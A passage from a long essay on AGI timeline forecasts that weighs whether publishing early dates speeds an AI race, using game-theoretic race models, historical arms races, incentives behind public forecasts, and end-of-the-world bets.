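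These recollections can all be true without anyone having given a false date. Cotra published her own estimate, and her draft stated that it did not represent the institution's view. If colleagues with earlier estimates published nothing, outsiders would naturally take hers as the organisation's position and think it expected AI later than many of its staff did. Her milestone was also unusually demanding, so a colleague could have expected AGI in 2035 and still agreed with her estimate of 2050 for that milestone. Matthew Barnett said in the discussion that his own median for it was still around 2045.

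One researcher in the discussion also raised, and rejected, the cynical idea that Open Philanthropy had held back a report until early dates became respectable. The report, Tom Davidson's study of how quickly AI might progress once it began to speed up its own development, pointed to significantly earlier dates than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT. The researcher noted that the funder's big reports usually took more than a year and went through a long expert review. He also doubted that a large, badly run organisation could have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy, polished the report and got it past its communications staff in only two months.

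Someone who had done much of the engineering for the report confirmed part of this. The basic model and argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking how robust the results were, and an almost final version was ready well before ChatGPT's release.

This explains most of the delay, but it weakens the argument that two months was too short. If the report was nearly finished, the organisation only had to decide to release it, which even a slow organisation can do in two months. Still, a final round of review would explain the remaining gap just as well, and nobody who worked on the report has described an instruction to wait. Both replies answered an imagined cynic rather than the person who remembered the confidential talk. Davidson's report could have followed an ordinary schedule even if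 two of the funder's advisers had asked an audience to keep quiet in 2018.

Yudkowsky criticises Open Philanthropy's staff but does not accuse them of lying about their dates. On the second forum, he calls them "very earnest people" who were trying to work out what was true. He thinks they ended up with beliefs that suited their funders and friends because they did not realise how hard this is to avoid. If he is right, their published dates were too late because their private estimates were also too late.

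## Whether publishing a short date speeds up a race

People who kept short estimates private, or advised others to, often feared that talk of an early date would bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous. They argued that a credible early date convinces people that AGI is near, that some of those people then put money into AI or start rival projects, and that the rivals cut safety work to avoid losing.

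A forecast does this kind of harm only if each of several steps happens. In an invented example, a blog post has a one-in-ten chance of convincing someone with money to spend. That person then has a one-in-five chance of investing, and the new money has a one-in-two chance of making developers less careful. The post therefore has a 1% chance of doing harm. That chance is small, but the harm could be enormous, and hundreds of people might write such posts.

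### From a date to a belief

Written arguments often fail to change experts' minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their answers significantly. The readings did not concern AGI dates, so this is only indirect evidence.

Technical results can fail to persuade too. The writer Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 met "no fanfare and much scoffing" when it was published in May 2020. The model was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and many readers thought the improvement too small to justify the cost. According to one forum commenter, Meta's researchers didn't accept until ChatGPT came out that bigger models could lead beyond human intelligence. If a working model and a paper about it convinced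 few competitors, a date alone would probably have convinced even fewer.

But some forecasts do change minds. METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 brought Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward by about three years. He already followed the subject closely and trusted METR, which had seen evidence he could not see. A forecast is therefore most likely to change minds when it comes from someone with inside knowledge and reaches people who know how to interpret it.

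### From a belief to money and rivals

Jessica Taylor said that someone had discouraged her from writing about dates, and this started an argument on LessWrong in 2021. One participant asked whether anyone would defend the idea that such a post could speed up AI. Another partly defended it, saying that talk of short timelines had somewhat influenced research into scaling (how models improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power). In this participant's view, that research then somewhat influenced OpenAI's decision to build much larger models, which sped up progress by "a decent amount".

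This is the most specific claim that talk of early dates has already sped up AI, but the commenter did not name a researcher influenced by such talk. It could also be that people expected AGI early because they already believed in scaling. The commenter didn't think the effect was huge and guessed that the benefits of public discussion outweighed it.

A third participant thought the worry made sense in 2017 but not in 2021, because "the horse has left the barn". The first defender disagreed, saying that most AI companies still did not take scaling seriously and more could join the race. The reply was that a company leader who had ignored GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything OpenAI had written about them would hardly change course because of another LessWrong post. The defender agreed that one more post would make little difference, but had come to believe that many important people in AI read the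 site.

The post *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes to forecasts should not alter what people do about AI. In a later exchange about the post, someone asked why people worried about AI would tell the public that AGI was near, since an investor who believed this but did not believe AGI was dangerous would rush to put money into the race.

The post may have been referring to a paper whose corresponding author replied that he had worried about this before publishing, but that it did not seem to have happened. The venture capitalists he heard from wanted to fund small companies that build products on existing models, because their funds were too small to invest in the biggest AI developers. He hadn't noticed any jump in Nvidia's share price. In his experience, people who sincerely expected AGI soon were nearly always frightened by it. Those who were only excited had usually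 taken "short timelines" to mean that AI companies would earn a hundred times as much within five years.

This is first-hand evidence, but it is weak. A share price moves for too many reasons to reveal a small effect, and he admitted the people who contact him are not a fair sample. He also suspected the largest investors think they have better information than anything he could publish. If so, his paper would not have influenced them, although a private briefing from a company might.

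### The date and the reasons for it

An engineer can't learn what to build from a bare date, but might learn it from the reasons behind the date. A participant in the 2021 argument thought giving reasons was risky if they pointed to an obscure line of research, or if they added new evidence for a well-known idea that most developers doubted, as they doubted scaling at the time. He thought posting a bare date on LessWrong was harmless. He was less sure it would be harmless for a famous researcher or politician to announce in a major newspaper that a focused project could build AGI today.

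One objection is that a forecaster would need to know the path to AGI very precisely to reveal much. If AGI were close enough for one person to see the path, others would probably find it soon anyway. This is a fair reason to doubt most claims of dangerous knowledge, though finding the path even a few months earlier can matter to companies that are only a few months apart.

A claim made without reasons can also prompt people to look for them. According to a commenter on LessWrong, the United States justified its Space Shuttle by saying it would save money, but the figures plainly did not support this. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for the shuttle, so they built a copy to be ready when they learned what that use was. There was no secret use, but if there had been, asking what the Americans knew might have helped the Soviets find it. An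 unexplained early date from a respected AI researcher could likewise lead people to ask what the researcher knows.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, took this possibility seriously in its policy on hazardous information. The policy covers code, techniques and theories that would make training faster. It also covers Conjecture's interest in a publicly known technique, because revealing that interest could draw other developers' attention to the technique. By that standard, a forecaster who moves a date earlier the week after a particular result comes out also reveals hazardous information, because the timing suggests that the forecaster thinks the result is important.

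One proposal is for forecasters to publish the full spread of probabilities and say how much of it rests on reasons they won't share. A researcher might attribute 40% of her forecast to technical ideas she keeps private and explain the rest, which comes from historical trends and other people's forecasts. Readers can then use the forecast knowing what they cannot check. Daniel Kokotajlo's mention of private information in December 2025 was a simpler version of this.

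### Why rivals might cut safety

The third link has the most theory behind it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

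A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill usually matters much more than cutting corners. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as

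*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader with a rival close behind takes large risks, while one that is far ahead can afford to be careful.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for three example races:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
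|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Each race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If teams know only their own capability (private knowledge), the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If they know everyone's (public knowledge), the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. As *μ* rises, close races become rarer, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *μ* is high. Private knowledge is more dangerous in the second race, where both enmity and *μ* are low. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger of knowing more an information hazard.

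In this model, even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that assumption with an element of luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

*P* = e<sup>*m k*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*m k*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*m k*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

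The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. When *m* is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so neither state cuts much.

Revealing capabilities leads states that learn they are far apart in capability to compete less, but it leads states that learn they are close to cut safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the main worked example, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. A race in which states know no one's capability, including their own, is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own.

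Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical races. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival responded by racing. But openness can also prevent a race. States such as Argentina and Brazil know how far they are behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

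### What the models say about dates

Both models deal with what competitors know about one another's capabilities. A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" is an estimate of when the race will end, not of which team is ahead, and neither model includes calendar dates. Both also fix the number of competitors at the start, so neither can show whether a forecast would lead anyone to join a race.

A forecast could still affect the quantities in the models. For example, it could raise the number of teams by attracting new developers. In the table above, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public, a larger change than any from making private capabilities public.

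A forecast could also make a race seem more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe that decisiveness, *m*, is high. An early draft of their work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that an AI race would be more decisive if success came from giving known methods more computing power, and less decisive if nobody knew which algorithms would work. Forecasting AGI soon because scaling works would therefore be more dangerous than forecasting it soon through a method nobody has found yet.

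The models apply most directly when an insider's forecast also reveals what the insider's company can do. METR's report led forecasters to change their dates, and it also showed Anthropic's competitors how quickly Anthropic was progressing. Under the second model, this should have made close rivals less careful and distant ones less inclined to compete.

In theory, rivals can believe in a prize without cutting safety. In the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI companies were regularly publishing their results while still investing significantly in safety, contrary to the first model's prediction. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

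### Races against opponents who were not racing

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. As Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942, but the Americans did not know this and carried on. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

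Estimates of how long an atomic bomb would take to build affected decisions in both Germany and the United States. German officials and physicists expected it to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and this was one of their reasons for not trying. In the United States, early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast the remaining time accurately, and the government drastically increased funding.

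This is probably the best historical evidence that a credible early date can attract funding. But the governments were at war, and the American estimate came with calculations that engineers could use. The example supports concerns about publishing detailed reasons much more than concerns about publishing a year.

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg worked on preventing a Soviet surprise attack as an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 a new American estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. The United States kept building missiles and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

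In both cases, a mistaken belief about a rival helped start a race. A forecast of AGI can encourage such a belief without mentioning a rival, since officials who hear that AGI is possible by 2030 may well ask who else is trying to build it. A commenter on Belfield's post gives a possible example from before the Second World War. Japan supposedly began developing biological weapons because Western writers were warning about them and calling for a ban, which the Japanese took as a sign that Western countries already had programmes.

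Other commenters thought Belfield's examples relied too much on hindsight. Nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and the consequences of ignoring a real one would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew then. Another critic objected that he had focused on cases where people overestimated an enemy. The United States also made the opposite mistake when it expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build the bomb it tested in 1949. Belfield answered that he meant the stories as warnings and was not claiming that overestimates are more common.

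### What silence costs

Secrecy helped to keep both races going. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme and left the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to do so for that reason. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why. The government classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret, so most people who believed in the missile gap did not learn that it was imaginary. In both cases officials concealed evidence that a rival was further behind than people thought, which is closer to hiding a late date than an early one.

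If AI researchers keep their forecasts private, others cannot correct their mistakes. A commenter in a LessWrong argument about secrecy thought this would lead safety researchers to work on the wrong problems and waste time rediscovering one another's arguments. He thought secrecy would also make it harder for them to coordinate and make the field look less credible to outsiders. He added that publishing a forecaster's reasoning is less dangerous the more likely the reasoning is to be wrong, because rivals would learn less from it.

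The usual answer is that a researcher who knows something dangerous cannot prove it without revealing it, so she must either share it or let people suspect that she is making excuses. Another participant suggested that she could show it to someone both sides trust, who would say only whether it was dangerous. This would work for a specific technical idea, but few people would go to that trouble over a general impression that AGI is near.

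Withholding a short forecast also delays preparation. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people who took short timelines seriously used them to argue for safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies. All of these take years, and few people will start without some reason to think time is short. *Enough about AI timelines* is right that a change from 2033 to 2031 should rarely alter anyone's plans, but someone who learns that informed people expect AGI in 2030 instead of 2060 may need entirely different plans.

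Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI development would intensify the race, because rivals would speed up when a company announced a milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he now thinks they will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to tell the public what their best systems can do and to let outside scientists study them, while keeping the systems themselves secure.

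If announcing real milestones would not speed up rivals, publishing a forecast is even less likely to. But one commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so detailed disclosures could still show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money. Another commenter thought investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, while the wider public could dismiss it as hype. If so, secrecy mostly keeps information from the public, who might slow the race down.

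Secrets are also hard to keep. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 21%. If a group tries to hide an early date, the date may therefore spread as a rumour, without the reasoning or uncertainty that a published forecast would include.

### Silence and false statements

Silence can mislead the public even when nobody states a false date. Suppose five researchers expect AGI in 2030 and five expect it in 2060. If the first five say nothing because they fear speeding up a race, the public sees only the five forecasts of 2060 and wrongly concludes that the experts agree.

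People can avoid most of this by saying that they are withholding something. Conjecture calls this "meta-honesty" in its policy. Staff need not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked, they should say that they have a policy of hiding certain information and explain why. Anyone counting forecasts would then know that some are missing.

However, openly refusing to give a date can itself reveal the secret. If a researcher discusses dates freely when she expects AGI in 2060 but refuses when she expects it in 2030, people can infer the early date from her refusal. She can protect an early date only by refusing whatever she believes, and she needs to start before she has anything to hide. The public would then lose harmless late forecasts too, which is a drawback of keeping the secret without lying.

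A false late date would hide a forecaster's view more completely than silence, but it would also mislead the people she most wants to help, such as students choosing careers, safety researchers planning projects and officials deciding how urgently to act. If she says 2050 and expects 2030, someone who trusts her may begin a twenty-year project when she thinks only a few years remain. If she had said nothing, that person might have looked for other forecasts.

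A lie can also backfire. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production to make the United States back down, and the Americans responded by building more. A researcher who understates how near AGI is would be lying in the other direction, and might calm some investors. But if people found out, they would have reason to doubt her next warning, and perhaps her colleagues' warnings too. Deception would presumably do more damage than ordinary secrecy, which Armstrong and colleagues note can itself interfere with building trust and make agreements between competitors harder to reach.

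The strongest defence of giving a false date is that an honest answer, or even a refusal to answer, might set off a catastrophe. Anyone sure of that could reasonably think the lie justified, as many people would if a lie could save a life. But this requires great confidence in all three links between the answer and the catastrophe, and the evidence for them is thin. Silence also gives nearly the same protection and damages trust much less. On current evidence, withholding technical reasons is often defensible, withholding a date alone occasionally is, and giving a false date almost never is.

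Publishing an honest early date can also damage trust, because people may stop listening to a forecaster who said 2027 if AGI doesn't arrive that year. This is a good reason to publish the whole spread of probabilities and explain what would count against it, but not to change the date.

### How the balance has changed since 2017

In 2017 few AI companies were betting on scaling. A respected researcher who explained why it might lead to AGI within fifteen years could have been among the first to give a rival the idea, so caution about the reasons made some sense. Publishing only the date was less risky, since most people with money would have ignored it. Withholding the date would also have done a lot of harm, because few people were preparing for AGI and an early warning would have given others many more years to do so.

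The case for keeping a short date private is much weaker than it was in 2017. By late 2026, the heads of large AI companies were publicly giving dates only a few years away, and investors had already put enormous sums into AI, so one more researcher saying 2029 would do little to convince a competitor that AGI is worth pursuing. Anyone who does expect AGI by then also has little time left to warn people.

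The case for withholding the technical reasons behind a forecast may have become stronger. A detail that saves a rival three months matters more when several companies are close together and progress is fast. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting evidence from METR's report, although METR still published its conclusion about the pace of progress. A company can also use this reason to hide information that is only embarrassing, so outsiders need someone independent to check what it removes.

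Governments are the audience that an early date could still strongly influence. Belfield calculated in 2022 that an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year, and he worried that fear of a Chinese project might lead the United States to start one. A researcher who tells a head of government that AGI is two years away may give that leader a reason to regulate it or to build it first. The leader's choice could depend on whether the researcher also explains the danger, and on whether anyone has checked that the supposed rival is racing.

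## Pressures to state short dates, and ways to check what people believe

Researchers who fear a race to build AGI have a reason to hide an early date. But people also have reasons to state one, because it can bring in money, win attention and make officials listen. Public dates may therefore be earlier or later than people privately believe.

### The case that early dates pay

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that people face pressure to state short dates. The essay begins with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably come within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

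Taylor thinks money is one source of the bias. Someone asking for a large sum has to claim the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if success is near. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project got 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, by Taylor's account, but did not produce a simulated human brain.

Fear of a rival also brings in money. In 1982 Japan's government started a ten-year programme, Fifth Generation Computer Systems, to create artificial intelligence with computers that ran many logical inferences in parallel. It spent about $400 million. In response, American computer companies formed a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began its own long programme, which was to include self-driving tanks. By 1992 the Japanese had prototypes with up to 1,000 processors but no truly intelligent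 machine. Taylor quotes a New York Times article from that year in which some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more government support.

This testimony is second-hand and hedged, but it concerns motive, which the Human Brain Project case leaves open. It also shows that talking up a rival's progress can intensify a race, as the imaginary missile gap did.

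Secrecy then protects the early date, since critics can't find mistakes in reasons they haven't seen. Taylor thought the field also treated its open critics badly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. When the psychologist Gary Marcus listed things that deep learning couldn't do, researchers asked him for his own solutions, as though critics had to propose a route to AGI before they could say that nobody has one.

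She meant that most people were engaging in motivated reasoning, not consciously lying. She did not rule out AGI within 20 years, though she saw little merit in the technical arguments for it. The essay mentions that someone had discouraged her from writing about those arguments in case it sped up AI. Her later testimony left open what that article would have argued, but it would probably have been sceptical, so in her case the fear of a race seems to have held back an argument for late dates.

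### An equally good story in the other direction

Scott Alexander replied that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were professors. Another commenter thought this made things worse, because universities and think tanks sell advice, and a technology with great promise and great dangers gives people a strong reason to buy that advice. Nonprofit staff don't stand to profit, but their organisations still need donors.

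Alexander's other, stronger objection was that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. If people could write convincing essays like Taylor's whether or not the field leaned towards early dates, reading one should not change a reader's mind. Taylor answered that courts hear one side at a time, and that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying.

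Other commenters described pressure to state late dates. They said that many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and regarded late dates as the scientifically respectable view. One commenter listed prominent researchers who had told the public that AGI was far away, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. Zachary Lipton, whose reply to Marcus was quoted in Taylor's essay, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus that AGI would arrive soon. Taylor added a note to her essay, and also agreed that there was pressure towards mainstream opinions, which at the time included fairly late dates.

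Secrecy can also protect arguments for late dates from criticism. A commenter gave the example of Alice, who worries that terrorists will turn to biological weapons. If somebody publishes an article claiming that such weapons are very hard to make, Alice can't refute it without explaining how to make them. In the same way, a researcher whose reasons for expecting AGI soon would be dangerous to publish has to leave a bad argument for AGI in 2060 unanswered.

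A motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. To show how many people had been taken in, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by about 2029. That forecast looks far less foolish now. Six years after the essay, one participant wrote that they had been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that AI's boosters had been right about the direction "whatever their incentives".

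### How much a public date reveals

A motive does make a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. As an invented example, suppose a company head would announce "AGI within three years" with a probability of 90% if he believed it, and 60% if he didn't, because investors like to hear it. An onlooker who began with even odds that he believed it should move only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

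A professor with less to gain might have a 70% chance of saying the same thing if she believed it and a 10% chance if she didn't. Hearing it from her would raise the onlooker's estimate of the chance that she believes it to 88%.

By this reasoning, the stigma that once attached to early dates made them more believable. When a forecast of AGI within fifteen years invited ridicule, few people had a reason to give one insincerely. But the stigma also led many people who believed such forecasts to say nothing. A commenter on Taylor's essay described a student who hopes to advise governments and therefore keeps quiet about an unpopular view. He can't even say that he is hiding his view, because that would suggest he has something to hide.

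The stigma has faded most for company heads, and an early date can now help them attract investors, recruits and customers straight away, while the embarrassment of a missed date comes years later. But they also see unreleased systems, so their dates may reflect information that nobody else has. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a date comes from that information and how much from the incentive to name an early one. Todd's finding that these leaders were only slightly too optimistic about progress since early 2025 suggests that discounting their dates completely would have been a mistake.

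### Hassabis's provocative words

Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make people take AI seriously. Tom's Guide repeated the remark in October 2026, when he moved his AGI forecast earlier, but he made it in an interview in May, so he wasn't commenting on the new forecast.

In May, Hassabis closed Google's developer conference, after two hours of product announcements, by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a point at which AI drives change too fast for people to follow. Hassabis told Semafor a few hours later that his team had debated the line and that he had wanted to say what he really thought. He used "singularity" to mean the era people are already living in, which is a much milder claim than the usual meaning suggests.

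The following week, DeepMind's CEO acknowledged that the need for urgency was "partly why" he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative" (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He complained that his economist friends still weren't taking AI seriously enough.

He made the remark to explain his choice of words, months before he gave the October date. It is first-hand evidence that the head of a leading AI company chooses dramatic language for its effect, which is a reason to rely more on his numbers than on his metaphors.

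### The title of *AI 2027*

The best-documented argument about emphasising an early date is Yudkowsky's criticism of the title *AI 2027*. In December 2025, in the LessWrong discussion of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, he wrote that the name had sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains. He thought some of the harm would fall on more cooperative people. If 2027 passes uneventfully, the public may also stop listening to people who never named a year.

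A member of the project answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. He noted this as a possible error on his part. Daniel Kokotajlo then described the team's vote. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", his second "Crunchtime 2027" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He now thought only the third would have been better, and even that one came with a web address containing the year.

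Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the principle that people who believe in such an early date should say so loudly, so that others treat the danger as urgent and the forecasters can "stand corrected" if they turn out to be wrong.

That is a good defence of publishing a date, but the title doesn't quite fit it. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, so he thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI. If it did, the title would look wrong, but his forecast would still look fairly good. On another forum, a reader called it a bit disingenuous to choose the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors replied that Kokotajlo had changed his view late, when rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. The co-author saw nothing wrong with setting a scenario in any reasonably likely year, provided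 the authors were open about it.

The co-author added that he had probably also given some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure this had affected the decision. This is a mild, first-hand example of stressing the early end of an honest range, the opposite of what Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of doing. The authors had published their later medians, so anyone who read past the title could see them.

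Many people don't read past the title. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* included Kokotajlo's explanation that the team's dates were already later than 2027 at publication. Some of the loss of credibility that Yudkowsky predicted therefore came two years early. The loss may not last, since the group's November 2026 update again gave 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher.

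Early dates also get more attention than late ones, which can distort public discussion even if every forecaster is honest. In an online conversation in 2025, one participant said that most of the people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The other participant was surprised, because almost everything he heard was about AGI arriving in the next few years.

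### Bets on the end of the world

Critics often tell people with alarming forecasts to bet on them. An ordinary bet is useless if the forecast is that AI will kill everyone, because a pessimist who won would not be alive to collect. *Betting on bad futures* proposes a kind of loan instead. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and if the world survives, the pessimist repays the money with interest and a penalty for being wrong.

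The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017 and paid him $100 up front (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

Two later bets copied the design. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, thought in 2024 that AGI was at most five years away and would very probably be catastrophic. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he gave Colbourn $250 in 2026 in return for $500 in 2030.

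Since the money doubles each time, it is tempting to conclude that the pessimist must see at least a 50% chance of doom. But a dollar owed in thirteen years costs less than a dollar received today. If the chance that the world ends is *p*, the debt falls due after *T* years, and the pessimist discounts later money at a rate *r* a year, then taking the money is worthwhile when

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> / 2

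The table uses a discount rate of 5%, roughly what shares have earned after inflation over the long run.

| Bet | Years until repayment | Yearly interest, after inflation | Worthwhile if the chance of doom is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | 3.7 | 21% | 40% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | Under 4 | At least 19% | About 40% |

So the bet that Cotra's defenders cite against Yudkowsky is compatible with a chance of doom by 2030 as low as 6%. Even that may be too much to infer from it. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Whatever Yudkowsky believed about AI, Caplan's money was a good deal if other lenders would have charged him more than 5.5%, and a bad one if they would have charged less.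 Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates would stay low.

Yudkowsky said in the comments that the bet was partly a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. He warned that the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of his beliefs, but conceded that readers might learn something from his choice of year. Survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

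Colbourn accepted much worse terms, which would be stronger evidence of his beliefs if he had been betting only for money. Commenters told him that he could borrow more cheaply, and he said that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10%. But he said that his main motive was signalling, and that he would count it as a win if the publicity led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He would also have been more comfortable with a deadline of five years, but accepted an earlier one to get the first bet of its kind agreed. Someone who pays extra to publicise a belief very probably holds it, but the terms don't show how strongly he holds it, or for which year. Several commenters objected to the bet for that reason.

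Repayment is another difficulty, because the pessimist benefits only by spending the money, while the optimist wants assurance that it will be repaid. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 if Colbourn secured the debt against something like a building. Yudkowsky and others saw no financial gain for a pessimist who sets aside the amount he will owe, since that leaves him with less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Without security, the optimist has to trust someone who doesn't expect to face the consequences of defaulting. Colbourn said that only an immoral sociopath would plan to default.

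Caplan says people who took AI doom seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years, but he has never met a worried person who claimed to be doing so. His reasoning might hold for someone nearly certain of doom by a known date, but a person who puts the chance at 20% sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. Many worried people would also rather spend borrowed money on preventing the disaster than on enjoying themselves, and most people who feared nuclear war didn't spend all their savings.

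Some bets avoid the problem because the winner would still be alive to collect. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has transformed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. But $5,000 might mean very little if AI had made the world enormously rich. Caplan, who would have to pay, also judges whether the conditions are plausibly met, and the bet may take 18 more years to settle.

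All these bets test beliefs about catastrophe or economic change, and only indirectly test beliefs about when AGI will arrive. For example, a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and thinks it will be safe should be glad to take Caplan's side.

### Money, old records and anonymous answers

How people divide their money between now and later can reveal more about their beliefs than a small bet can. Colbourn said he was keeping about half of his money for more than five years from now, because he thought the world had about a 50% chance of lasting that long. His savings are consistent with his stated belief, but he reported both himself.

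Investments are harder to interpret. Shares in Nvidia could rise because AI sells well, long before it matches people at everything, so owning them is a poor guide to anyone's AGI date, though some people answer the demand for a bet by pointing out that they bought the shares and got rich. A company's heavy spending on chips is a poor guide for the same reason. Job advertisements for engineers don't show that a company's leaders secretly expect AGI to take decades, because a company that expects to automate its engineers in two years may still need more of them until then.

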